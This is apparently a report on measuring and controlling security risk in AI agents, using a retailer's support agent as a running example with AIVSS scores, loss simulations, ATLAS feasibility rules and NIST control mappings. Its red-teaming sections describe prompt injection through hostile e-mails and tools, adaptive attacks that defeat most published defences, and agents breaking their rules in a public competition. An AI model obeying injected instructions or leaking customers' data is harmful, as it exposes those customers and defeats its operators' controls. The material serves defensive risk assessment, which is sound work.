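| Autonomy | Acts in live systems without human approval | 1 |
| Tools | Broad tools with high authority | 0.5 |
| Language | Ordinary text directly drives tools and plans | 1 |
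| Context | Many signals from its surroundings drive decisions | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Highly variable behaviour with weak guardrails | 0.5 |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 |
| Persistence | Long-term memory across sessions | 1 |
| Identity | Takes on other roles while running | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Complex coordination with other agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | Alters its own tools, control flow or code | 0 |

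The scores add up to 5. Two formulas then produce the result:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS base score) × (sum of traits ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS base score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if working attack code or a detailed description exists, and 0.50 if the attack is only theoretical. OWASP sets the default at 0.97 because many attacks on agents consist of plain language that anyone can copy. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or no mitigation, 0.83 for partial mitigation and 0.67 for strong mitigation that the organisation has validated.

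If hostile e-mails have a base score of 6.0, the uplift is 4 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 1.94. Without mitigation, the final score is 7.94, which rounds to 7.9. If the shipping tool has a base score of 7.0, its final score is 8.5. Both scores fall in OWASP's "high" band, from 7.0 to 8.9. OWASP warns that its scores are ordinal, so assessors should not average them and should treat findings in the same band as equal priorities. The retailer therefore can't use AIVSS to decide which of the two to address first.

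OWASP's own worked cases have the same problem. In eight of the ten, the base scores range from 5.8 to 9.4, but the final scores range only from 8.9 to 10.0, and seven of them are critical. The uplift clearly changes the order of these eight only once, although OWASP says it can reshuffle findings significantly. A cascading failure (7.1 before, 9.4 after) overtakes an impersonation (7.4 before, 9.3 after), and both end up critical. A company with eight such findings could not tell from the final scores which to fix first.

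The formula also gives individual traits little weight. If a clerk approved everything the support agent did, autonomy would drop to 0, but the score for hostile e-mails would only fall from 7.9 to 7.6, unless the team also counted the approval as a mitigation. Mitigation has much more effect, because strong mitigation multiplies the score by 0.67. This lowers 7.9 to 5.3, which is below the base score of 6.0, although OWASP describes the base score as a floor. No strongly mitigated flaw can score above 6.7, which is medium. OWASP says the 0.67 is provisional and will need calibrating against real deployments.

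Some of a system's traits count twice in its risk score. In OWASP's example of tool misuse, the agent's connection to internal development systems raises the CVSS base score because the damage spreads to those systems. The connection also gives the agent full scores for tools and for multi-agent interaction.

The breakdown is more useful than the total. If the uplift is much larger than the base score, OWASP advises restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory rather than focusing on the technical flaw. The project is also developing decision trees that turn a severity band into an action for a particular organisation, which may suit a small retailer better than a decimal score.

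Model developers need a different severity score because they are often concerned with jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a CVSS-style rating for them. It grades a jailbreak by the capability an attacker gains, its scope and how easily people can use it.

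### Simulating losses in money

A finance director can't compare a risk score of 7.9 with the price of a control, but simulation produces an answer in dollars. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) lists threats as the starting point for such estimates. It groups 53 threats into nine domains: misuse, poisoning, privacy, adversarial inputs, biases, unreliable outputs, drift, supply chain and theft of intellectual property. Unlike the attack catalogues, it includes failures that need no attacker, such as invented facts and a model that becomes less accurate as the world changes.

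Each domain leads to one or more of five types of loss: confidentiality, integrity, availability, legal and reputation. Huwyler files prompt injection under misuse, so the retailer would begin there and break down the $20,000 for a successful e-mail:

- Confidentiality: $8,000 to investigate and to write to the affected customers.
- Integrity: nothing, because the attack changes no records.
- Availability: $2,000 for clerks who answer the mail while the agent is off.
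- Legal: $6,000 for advice and a possible fine.
- Reputation: $4,000 in lost profit from customers who leave.

The list makes it harder to forget a cost, and it is clear whom to ask for each amount. The list covers only the company's losses, so the ban on disclosing addresses has to remain in place regardless of the total.

Huwyler's workflow is to assess the system's exposure, choose threats, write concrete scenarios, estimate frequencies and losses, and set a financial reserve. The paper refers to six steps but lists five, and it contains no worked example with monetary figures. The central calculation is a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer simulates the same year many thousands of times. For each simulated year, it randomly draws a number of successful attacks and a loss for each one, then adds up the losses. Sorting the yearly totals shows how large the losses are in a typical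 year and how large they could be in a rare, bad one.

With a fixed loss per success and independent attacks, the retailer can work out the results exactly:

| | Hostile e-mails | Compromised shipping tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per year | $40,000 | $50,000 |
| Years without any loss | 14% | 95% |
| Loss not exceeded in 95% of years | $100,000 | $0 |
| Loss not exceeded in 99% of years | $120,000 | $1,000,000 |

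The company can budget for e-mails as a regular expense. Insurance makes more sense for the rare but huge loss from the tool.

Huwyler suggests the 95% figure in the third row as one basis for a reserve, but for the shipping tool that reserve would be zero. Slightly more than 95% of years pass without a loss, so the figure leaves out the rare disaster. Anyone who uses such a figure should also look at the 99% level and at the size of the loss beyond it.

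Simulation becomes necessary when losses vary. An altered tool might cost $200,000 if someone notices within an hour and $5 million if nobody notices for a month, and a single average would not show that range. But the simulation depends on the ranges people give it. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (2024), for example, combines a seven-step method for finding threats with a Monte Carlo simulation that uses expert estimates as inputs. Simulating 100,000 years instead of 1,000 makes the result smoother but adds no knowledge about attackers.

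Incident reports fill little of the gap. Huwyler classified 133 incidents that the public AI Incident Database received between May and November 2025. Misuse accounted for 81 of them, unreliable outputs for 36 and supply chain problems for 7. All 133 fitted into the taxonomy, which shows that its categories are broad enough. The counts can't give a frequency, because nobody knows how many AI systems were running without an incident. They also depend on what people report, and Huwyler suspects that companies leave many cases of bias and drift unreported. Huwyler also describes the data inconsistently, naming unreliable outputs and biases as the most common failures in the methods section but misuse in the results.

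Kovrr, a company that sells risk quantification, proposes estimating severity once per agent and reusing the figure for every route of attack. Its example is an agent that pays suppliers' invoices. Whether a poisoned invoice or another compromised agent misleads it, the agent can only do what its permissions allow. Reusing the figure saves work, but the result would be badly wrong for the retailer. The support agent has the same permissions in both attacks, but the altered tool does fifty times as much damage because it affects far more conversations. The method works only if the routes reach a similar number of sessions.

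### Fixed rules tied to ATLAS

Two experts can give the same simulation very different inputs. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, try to reduce this dependence on the assessor. They avoid probabilities altogether and ask how feasible each ATLAS technique is, given the defences for which there is evidence. Their method has four steps:

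1. An assessor inspects specified evidence, such as configuration files and scan reports, and scores each control from 0 (weakest) to 3 (strongest). The full list has 62 controls.
2. A program converts these into a score for each mitigation that ATLAS recommends. If a mitigation needs several controls together, the weakest one counts. If the controls are alternatives, the strongest one counts.
3. The program gives each technique a feasibility level from 0 to 3. If any core mitigation scores 0, feasibility is 3. It falls to 0 only if all core mitigations score 3 and all optional ones score at least 2.
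4. The system's owner assigns an impact from 0 to 3, again for each technique.

Suppose the retailer treats limited permissions and a filter for hostile text as the core mitigations against prompt injection by e-mail. Permissions score 2, the filter scores 1 and an optional logging system scores 2. Feasibility is 2 because the filter is weak. Better logging would not change that score, but removing the filter would raise it to 3. For the shipping tool, the core mitigation is a check on what the tool returns. The retailer has no such check, so feasibility is 3.

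The e-mails have an impact of 2 and the tool has an impact of 3, so multiplying gives scores of 4 and 9. The tool ranks first, as it did in dollars, but for a different reason. Huang and colleagues assume that the attacker already has the necessary access and can keep trying, so the difficulty of breaking into the shipping firm, which makes the attack rare, does not affect the score.

A test of the method covered five open-source AI projects and used only evidence from their public code repositories. This limited it to 15 of the 62 controls and to 54 techniques from a November 2025 version of ATLAS. Every technique had an impact score of 2, because the harm a successful attack would do to a project's users can't be judged from a repository. A second run of the program gave eight controls, including vulnerability scans and incident plans, the top score wherever they applied. The index in the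 table is the sum of feasibility × impact over all techniques.

| Project | Index before | Index after | Techniques at top feasibility, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| KServe | 198 | 184 | 19 and 19 |
| vLLM | 232 | 210 | 25 and 25 |
| Ultralytics | 298 | 256 | 42 and 38 |
| TorchServe | 268 | 230 | 30 and 25 |
| Cassava example | 324 | 266 | 54 and 43 |

The index fell by between 7% and 18%, but every project still had techniques at the top level, so its worst single score remained 3 × 2 = 6. General good practice doesn't remove an attack whose core defence is missing. In a smaller test that used real changes instead of altered scores, the researchers added an automatic list of software components and an automatic security scan to copies of KServe and vLLM. Exactly one technique moved down a level in each copy.

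An automated solver also checked the program's logic, and all 302 checks passed. They proved, among other things, that every permitted set of scores gets a result and that strengthening a control never makes an attack look more feasible. The second property matters because without it the scheme could penalise better security. The checks don't show that the rules accurately rate real attacks, and no part of the evaluation compared feasibility levels with attacks that succeeded or failed.

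The rules involve a good deal of judgement. When Huang and colleagues treated all the controls behind a mitigation as indispensable, every project scored the maximum of 324 both before and after the improvements, so the method could not distinguish careful projects from careless ones.

Assessors also disagree about the evidence. Two assessors who scored the same two projects agreed on 18 of 30 scores and differed by one level on 11 of the other 12. Huang and colleagues conclude that such differences are unlikely to dominate the results. That seems optimistic, because in seven of the 12 disagreements one assessor gave a 0 and the other a higher score, and a 0 on a core defence can push a technique straight to the top level.

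The method is most useful to the retailer for tracking changes over time. If feasibility rises after a software update, the team can trace the rise to a particular control and file. The team should score the full list of controls, because it includes a filter against prompt injection that is missing from the 15 controls in the evaluation.

### When the order flips

The ranking by expected loss depends on two particularly weak figures. The 1% success rate for e-mails comes from a small number of test messages, and the rate of one attempt per decade on the shipping tool is little more than a guess. Halving each figure, doubling it or leaving it unchanged gives nine combinations, and the table shows which risk is larger in each.

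| | Tool: 0.05 attempts a year ($25,000) | Tool: 0.1 attempts a year ($50,000) | Tool: 0.2 attempts a year ($100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mails: 0.5% succeed ($20,000) | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| E-mails: 1% succeed ($40,000) | E-mails | Tool | Tool |
| E-mails: 2% succeed ($80,000) | E-mails | E-mails | Tool |

The tool is the larger risk in six combinations and the e-mails in three. The e-mails become the larger risk if attempts on the tool come less than once every 12.5 years, or if more than 1.25% of the e-mails succeed. Nobody at the retailer could distinguish these values from the original ones, so the conclusion that the tool is the larger risk is weak. The estimates strongly support the conclusion that neither risk is negligible, because even the lowest estimate for either is $20,000 a year.

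Asking the shipping firm about past break-ins would be of limited help. If attempts come once a decade on average, about 37% of decades have none, so a clean ten-year record is consistent with the retailer's estimate. Records from many similar firms would be better evidence.

The retailer may not need to settle the ranking. Suppose the tracking tool could pass the model only a parcel's status code and no free text, at a cost of $8,000 a year. If this cuts the chance of a successful attack from 50% to 5%, it saves $45,000 a year on the central estimate and $22,500 on the lowest, so it is worth buying in all nine cases. More precise estimates are worth paying for only when they could plausibly change what the company does.

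### Whether such numbers mislead

A sceptic would say that the $50,000 should never have appeared in a table, because it is the product of three guesses but looks like an accounting figure. By the time it reaches the board, the ranges are usually gone and somebody is comparing it with other spending, such as new delivery vans. An engineer who wants a bigger budget can also double the estimated loss, and nobody will be able to prove the new figure wrong.

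The usual reply is that leaving the estimate unstated doesn't make it any better founded. If the retailer spends its whole security budget on e-mail because that is where the attacks are, it is also assuming, perhaps without having thought about it, that an attack on the shipping tool is very rare or would do little damage. Other people can correct the estimate only if it is written down. If the team writes "one attempt in ten years", someone who used to work at the shipping firm can object that there were two break-ins last year.

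The reply is right about the evidence, but it doesn't fully answer the worry about how people react. People may trust a hunch more than they should when it is stated as $50,000, because the figure sounds like a finding. A red cell in a matrix or a severity score such as an AIVSS score of 8.5 also looks authoritative, and it is harder to challenge because nobody can say what it would mean for it to be wrong. By contrast, an estimate of two successful e-mails a year will look doubtful after a year with fifteen.

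The retailer can reduce the danger by reporting a range and the main reason for the uncertainty. "Roughly $25,000 to $100,000 a year, mainly because we don't know how often anyone attacks the shipping firm" is less impressive than "$50,000", but the finance director can see from it how much to rely on the estimate and what would improve it. The retailer should also record whether each input came from a test, a log, a supplier's answer or a guess. If nobody will defend even a range, the retailer should state that in the entry, and it can still limit what the agent can read.

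## How security tests feed the risk estimate

The retailer's estimate of $40,000 a year for hostile e-mails uses a 1% success rate from a small security test. If 3 of 300 test messages worked, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 3%, and the expected loss anywhere from $12,000 to $120,000 a year. Even this range assumes that the test messages resemble what real attackers will send.

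### What a security test measures

In a security test, people or programs attack an AI system and count how often they achieve a goal they defined beforehand. A fixed benchmark uses previously collected attacks. It is easy to rerun, so it is useful for comparing two models or checking an update. In a human red team, people try to break the system and change their approach when something fails. An automated red team uses a program, often another language model, to write attacks and adjust them based on the results.

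Testers also need a way to tell whether an attack succeeded. The retailer can check whether a refund appears in its ledger. A test for racist replies needs a judge, and developers often use an AI model. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Attacker Moves Second* that attacks can fool these judges too, and they checked their own successful attacks by hand.

An attack success rate can be used as the "chance of success" in the expected-loss formula only if both cover the same steps. The retailer's engineers sent their refund messages straight to a copy of the agent, but real e-mails pass through a spam filter first. If the filter stops 40% of hostile messages and the agent obeys 4% of the rest, the chance per e-mail sent is 60% × 4% = 2.4%. This estimate is probably too low, because people who can get past a spam filter are likely to write better messages for the agent too.

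### Success over repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent (the result of one doesn't change the chances of another), then for n tries:

Chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in 10 tries, 63% in 100 and 95% in 300.

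The expected-loss formula uses the average number of successes, so it doesn't need this calculation. A hundred attempts with an average success rate of 1% produce one success on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. For refund fraud, the finance director wants to know this average. But a single disclosure breaks the ban on disclosing addresses, so there the company needs to know the chance of at least one success.

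Real tries are not independent. Attackers learn from their failures, which makes later tries more likely to succeed, but the company may also notice the failures and block the sender. Targets also differ in how vulnerable they are. If each try has a 1% chance of succeeding against any agent, 100 tries against one agent have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If one agent in a hundred is vulnerable to every attack and the others to none, 100 tries against a randomly chosen agent have only a 1% chance of succeeding, although the average success rate per try is the same.

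The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports benchmark figures from the security company Gray Swan that show the effect. The right-hand column applies the formula to the measured rate for one try.

| Tries | Measured success against Claude Opus 4.5 | If tries were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The formula works reasonably well for ten tries but badly for a hundred, because by then attacks have already succeeded against the easy targets and most further tries are against the hard ones. A company therefore has to test with a hundred tries to find out what a hundred can achieve.

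### A competition with 1.8 million attempts

Gray Swan ran a public red-teaming competition from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute and several leading developers as sponsors. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated settings for a share of $171,800 in prizes. Participants tried to make the agents, which had simulated tools, break explicit rules. AI judges assessed the attempts first, and human experts decided appeals.

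Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model broke its rules repeatedly for every type of behaviour that participants targeted. The success rates below are shares of user sessions:

| What the attack achieved | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Prohibited action through a tool | 4.2% | 36.8% |
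| All categories | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Indirect attacks worked almost five times as often as direct ones, which is a concern for an agent whose job is to read documents and tracking results.

The overall success rate was 12.7% per session but about 3.4% per attempt (62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts). The retailer needs a rate per attempt if it counts hostile e-mails, while a rate per session is closer if it counts fraudsters, since each may write several times. Multiplying the number of e-mails by the session rate would make the expected loss nearly four times too high.

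The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks for a benchmark and ran it on 19 models. A single try made models break their rules for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, and with ten tries the share approached 100% for most models. These rates are high partly because the benchmark contains only attacks that had already worked on some model. The benchmark is better suited to comparing models than to estimating what an average fraudster will achieve.

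Attacks also carried over from one model to another, especially between models from the same developer. If the retailer buys a second model to check the first one's refunds, it should not multiply the two failure rates as if they were independent, because an e-mail that works on one model may well work on the other.

The competition tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.5 and o3, which their developers have since replaced, so its percentages are historical. The difference between sessions and attempts, and the way attacks transfer, still matter to anyone designing a test.

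### Defences against attackers who adapt

The competition tested models, whereas Nasr and colleagues tested 12 recent defences that people add to models. The defences were of four kinds: instructions in the prompt, extra training on known attacks, filters that screen text, and checks that depend on something the attacker doesn't know. The defences' original evaluations had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, often on fixed sets of attacks. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack method they expected to work best, tuned it to that defence and gave it plenty of computing power.

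Most of the defences then failed more than 90% of the time. The failure rate of Spotlighting, which marks the trusted parts of a text for the model, rose from about 1% on a fixed benchmark to above 95%. The rate for Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, rose from 2% to 96%. PIGuard, the most resistant filter, still failed 71% of the time. MELON, one of the defences with a hidden check, failed 76% of the time against an attacker who didn't know how it worked and 95% against one who did.

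More than 500 people also took part in a red-teaming contest for the study. In a selected subset of cases, together they succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. This is a good reason to include people in a test, but weak evidence that a single tester would beat the automated search, because it compares a whole crowd with one program.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether a determined attacker could break a defence at all, and deliberately ignored how much effort it would take. A success rate of 95% is therefore not the chance that the retailer's next fraudster will succeed. They acknowledge that filters still stop some unsophisticated attacks.

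The retailer could use separate rates for casual and determined attackers. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 fraudulent e-mails a year are ordinary and work 4% of the time, while ten come from people who have studied the agent and succeed 90% of the time. The expected number of successes rises from 40 to about 49, and the expected loss before the approval rule rises from $3,600 to about $4,400. The determined attackers raise the expected loss by less than a quarter, unless they also go after larger sums.

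For the woman in hiding, the most important attacker is her former partner, who has a strong motive and may keep writing for months. A rate from 300 prepared messages is nearly useless for estimating his chances, and an adaptive test would be a much better guide.

The study used models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, which are now old. Leading developers have since added more adaptive attacks to their own tests.

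### Figures from recent system cards

A system card is a developer's report on a model and how the developer tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, has unusually detailed results for indirect prompt injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's figures from an August update.

| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
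|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan benchmark, 1,804 fixed attacks | 0.1% after 1 try, 0.7% after 10, 1.0% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Same benchmark | 0.4% after 1 try, 3.6% after 10, 4.8% after 15 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Same benchmark | 9.2% after 15 tries |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Coding tasks, automated attacker with 200 tries per task | 9.26% of tries, 31 of 40 tasks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own indirect tests | 3.77% on average |

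Fable 5.1 had very different results in two tests. In the coding part of the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded 0.3% of the time after 15 tries, while the automated attacker succeeded on 9.26% of single tries. Neither figure includes Anthropic's special safeguards against prompt injection. The tasks differed, but much of the gap probably comes from the automated attacker, which had trained on the same 40 tasks used in its test. It could have been stronger if Gray Swan, which trained it against earlier Claude models, had adapted it to Fable 5.1.

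The automated attacker's successes were unevenly spread across the tasks. If every try had an independent 9.26% chance of success, 200 tries per task would almost certainly have broken all 40 tasks, but nine were never broken. With the safeguards switched on, the success rate fell to 2.05% of tries, and 18 tasks were broken. Without those safeguards, attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, an earlier model, succeeded on only 0.3% of tries, so a company can't assume that a newer model is more resistant to attack.

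The same model can get different scores on what looks like the same test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a rate of 2.0% after 15 tries for Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, but the September card gives 4.8%, probably because Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its results. Anthropic also leaves out models that participants attacked in the recent competitions, because the collected attacks fit those models too well.

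Attack success rates depend heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in one coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. For browser agents running Claude Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports rates of 31.5% without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The retailer builds its own agent, so it has to find out which of the developer's safeguards come with the model and which protect only the developer's own products.

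Comparing developers is harder. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered one kind of connection, used known attacks and gave a robustness score, where higher is better. Copying that score into a risk register as an attack success rate would make a good result look bad. OpenAI later tested GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-Red, an automated red team it trained for the purpose. About 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded, compared with 3.77% for indirect ones, a difference in the same direction as in the 2025 competition.

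Developers have released successors to most of the models in the table. Anthropic's *System Card* (22 September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but also describes the model as more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. Claude Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. However, jailbreaks come from the user, and a model can improve against them without improving equally against instructions hidden in a document.

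The trend is still encouraging. On the same version of the Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate after 15 tries was 6.5% for Fable 5 and 1.0% for Fable 5.1. For tasks with tools, which are closest to the support agent's work, it was 0.0%. That zero doesn't belong in the risk register, because it doesn't cover the retailer's own agent.

### What tests cannot supply

A test can't show how often attackers will try. The retailer's engineers sent 300 messages because they had time for that many, and the number is unrelated to how many fraudsters there are. As TechRepublic points out, OpenAI's percentages measure successful attempts in test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use. Frequency estimates have to come from the company's logs, its suppliers or incidents at similar firms.

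A test also doesn't measure what an attacker gains. The engineers count a $5 refund and a $500 refund as one success each, but the larger refund will attract more fraudsters, who will keep trying for longer. Raising the limit for automatic refunds could therefore increase both the number of attempts and the loss per success, even if the success rate stayed at 4%.

Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests are harsher than real attacks, because real attackers don't know the system and risk detection with every attempt. This is reasonable for a coding agent inside a company but less convincing for a support agent that answers the public, since a fraudster can make a small purchase, write to the real agent and see how it responds. The retailer therefore can't simply treat the published rate as an upper limit for such an agent.

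Test results also become outdated when the agent's tools or data change. Even the model may change between two requests. In the Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic's filters for dangerous topics sent roughly half of Fable 5.1's coding runs to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The fallback did not worsen the results there, but the test measured a particular combination of models and filters. The retailer should repeat its tests after any change to the model, instructions, tools or text sources, and record the date and configuration with each result.

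If 300 independent attack attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, or ten successes among 1,000 e-mails a year. This estimate applies only to attacks like those in the test. Similarly, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that a lack of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

### Whether test results are objective

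An engineer at the retailer might argue that the company should set its priorities mainly by test results, because the success rate is the only objective number in the calculation. Attempts per year are a guess, and the loss per success depends on what people think a lost customer is worth. The 4% success rate came from an experiment that anyone with the same messages and the same copy of the agent could repeat.

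Test results depend on what the testers choose to test. The team tested e-mails because it was already worried about them, and nobody has yet tested a hostile delivery note. The testers also decided how many tries to allow, how skilled the attacker should be and what would count as success. The Gray Swan benchmark concentrates on irreversible harm such as stolen data and unintended payments, so a model could do well on it and still give a small discount to anyone who lies politely. The results for Fable 5.1, 0.3% and 9.26%, show how much such choices can matter.

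A low attack success rate is only as reliable as the choice of attacks, which is a matter of judgement. But if a message gets the agent to pay out money, the weakness exists, whatever the tester's reasons for sending that message. Nasr and colleagues similarly hold that experiments can show that a defence is broken but cannot prove that it is robust.

The retailer also has objective inputs other than success rates, contrary to the engineer's claim. The refund ledger records actual payments, and a count of hostile messages in last year's mail is at least as factual as a laboratory result, though it misses messages nobody recognised as hostile. Testing can show the retailer where it is wrong before an attacker does. The AI RMF's Measure function calls for assessors who did not build the system, and the retailer could let them choose some of the attacks, including a few on entry points that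 its own team considers safe.

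## How risks and attacks are matched to controls

The retailer's risk register starts from the harm, which is one customer's address reaching another customer, while its attack map starts from the inbox and a hidden instruction. Both lead the retailer to the same control, limiting which old case notes the agent can open.

The map shows where a control has to go, and the register shows how strict it has to be. An attack catalogue might prompt a cap on refunds, but whether $30 is low enough depends on the finance director's tolerance of $2,000 a year.

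### SAFE-AI step by step

SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, gives each control a family and a number. AC-06, for example, is the least privilege control in the access control family. NIST also sorts controls into low, moderate and high baselines, which are starting sets for systems where a breach would do limited, serious or severe damage.

The catalogue covers IT systems in general, so it doesn't single out the controls that matter most for an AI agent. In SAFE-AI, Kressel and colleagues try to fill this gap with a table of 40 threats. Each row names a related attack technique, usually from MITRE ATLAS, and lists controls for the system elements concerned (environment, AI platform, AI model or AI data). It also describes the residual risk. The table fits into three steps of NIST's Risk Management Framework:

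1. Prepare: the organisation appoints AI specialists, reconsiders its risk tolerance for AI and checks whether the controls that its systems share also suit AI.
2. Select: the team goes through the threats, chooses controls for each element and writes them into the system's security plan.
3. Assess: assessors interview the system's owner, using prepared questions for each control.

Most of the 100 controls in the table are ordinary. The table lists 85 of them in at least one baseline and 78 in the moderate one. Least privilege appears in ten of the 40 rows, including those for stolen models and insider threats. Teams with different starting points end up with similar controls because attacks vary far more than the ways to restrict access.

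Some of the table's pairings fit better than others. Kressel and colleagues pair configuration errors with "Active Scanning", a technique an attacker might use to look for such errors. The row on evading a model mentions an "IRS gatekeeper", so at least part of the table seems to come from work on tax forms. The table dates from April 2025, before ATLAS gained most of its agent techniques. The retailer's altered shipping tool has no row of its own and fits best under "Insecure Plugin Design".

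### From a hostile e-mail to a named control

The hostile e-mails that request other customers' notes match the row "Indirect Prompt Injection", which is linked to the ATLAS technique AML.T0051. All six controls in that row belong to the AI platform, meaning the software around the model. The right-hand column lists one possible use of each control at the retailer.

| Control | Use for the support agent |
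|---|---|
| AC-06, least privilege | The search tool returns notes only about the customer who is writing |
| AU-06, review of audit records | A clerk checks a sample of the agent's searches every week |
| CM-05, access restrictions for change | Only two engineers can edit the agent's instructions |
| SI-03, malicious code protection | A scanner checks attachments |
| SI-04, system monitoring | An alarm sounds when one conversation opens many customers' notes |
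| SI-10, input validation | A program strips invisible text from e-mails |

The first control offers the most protection here if the search tool takes the customer's number from a login rather than from the model. A hidden instruction may still manipulate the model, but the search will return nothing about anyone else. In a neighbouring row on excessive agency, Kressel and colleagues recommend this kind of design, in which developers track the user's authorisation and enforce it in the systems the AI calls.

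The login matters because e-mail sender addresses are easy to forge. The former partner of the woman in hiding could write in her name and ask about her last order, without any prompt injection. The retailer therefore also needs IA-08, the identification of outside users, which the SAFE-AI table lists under identity spoofing. If attackers get past the login 5% of the time, and this is independent of whether they fool the model, the success rate falls from 1% to 0.05% and the expected loss from these e-mails falls from $40,000 to $2,000 a year. The company tolerates no disclosure of addresses, though, so it should still remove them from the notes.

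At the assessment, one prepared question for AC-06 is what keeps the language model from having too much autonomy and limits it to the information it needs. The expected answer is a sentence with blanks for the company's procedures and permissions. The owner has to list the permissions to complete it, but can fill in every blank and still describe a badly designed agent. The assessor should also ask the agent for another customer's note and check that the search tool doesn't return it.

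The choice of row can change the list of controls. If a team files the same e-mail under "Direct Prompt Injection", the list loses least privilege, audit review and restrictions on change, and gains AC-03, access enforcement. The prepared question for AC-03 is about how the organisation approves access to the chat, which makes sense for an assistant inside a company but doesn't help with an inbox that anyone can write to. Teams should read both rows, and the one on excessive agency.

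Kressel and colleagues say controls for a model bought from outside are typically "hybrid", with the developer and the buyer each responsible for part of the work. Here, the developer encrypts the stored weights, the retailer restricts the search tool, and both keep logs. The security plan needs to record who does which part, or each firm may assume the other is doing it.

### NIST's control overlays

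NIST is preparing its own selections of controls for AI, called overlays. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, overlay writers can select and modify controls from the SP 800-53 catalogue, add guidance, and set values the catalogue leaves open, such as how often to run a scan. NIST does not require organisations to use these overlays.

The project began in 2025 as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). In October 2026 NIST replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in the name, which shortens to COSIS. It covers five use cases:

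- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single AI agent
- using several agents together
- security controls for AI developers

The support agent falls under the first and third, and neither has a draft yet. On 20 October 2026, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, had only a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI from January 2026. In that outline, NIST (2026) planned public drafts of the method and the predictive overlay by the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June. The volume on agents is last in the planned order, and NIST hopes to complete the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

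The outline shows that NIST intends to match attacks from its 2025 taxonomy to controls, identify the controls that the moderate baseline already includes, and tailor the selection to the use case. Five of the 11 example controls are in the moderate baseline. NIST leaves the wording of all 11 requirements unchanged but adds explanations. For vulnerability scanning, it also proposes scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals that the organisation sets.

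The explanation of AC-06 extends least privilege to software services and AI agents. NIST suggests giving training pipelines, live services and monitoring agents separate identities. This would also help the retailer, because if the support agent and the invoice reader shared an account, the company could not remove a permission from one without removing it from the other.

NIST assumes that an organisation using the overlays already has a security programme and has implemented the moderate baseline. A federal agency may well meet these conditions, but a small retailer probably doesn't, and an overlay alone wouldn't provide the programme or the baseline controls. NIST asked reviewers for alternatives to this assumption.

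### OWASP's crosswalk

A company subject to several frameworks also has to avoid duplicating work. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, released on 1 September 2026, matches 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including MITRE ATLAS, the EU AI Act and documents from NIST and ISO. OWASP suggests using the crosswalk to find controls for a particular risk, look for gaps and turn OWASP guidance into a security and compliance programme.

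An earlier version of such a tool, Guilherme Junior's *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, matches 41 vulnerabilities from three lists (on language models, agents and data security) to 20 frameworks. Each file covers one list and one framework, and shows which of the framework's controls address each vulnerability. The retailer could test its agent once, then use the files to work out where the results belong in a customer's security questionnaire and in an ISO audit.

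The earlier version also has a web page where users select the frameworks they implement and see their gaps, which Guilherme Junior advertises as taking 60 seconds. The score is based on the frameworks a company says it follows, so a retailer could score well even if nobody has checked what its agent is allowed to do.

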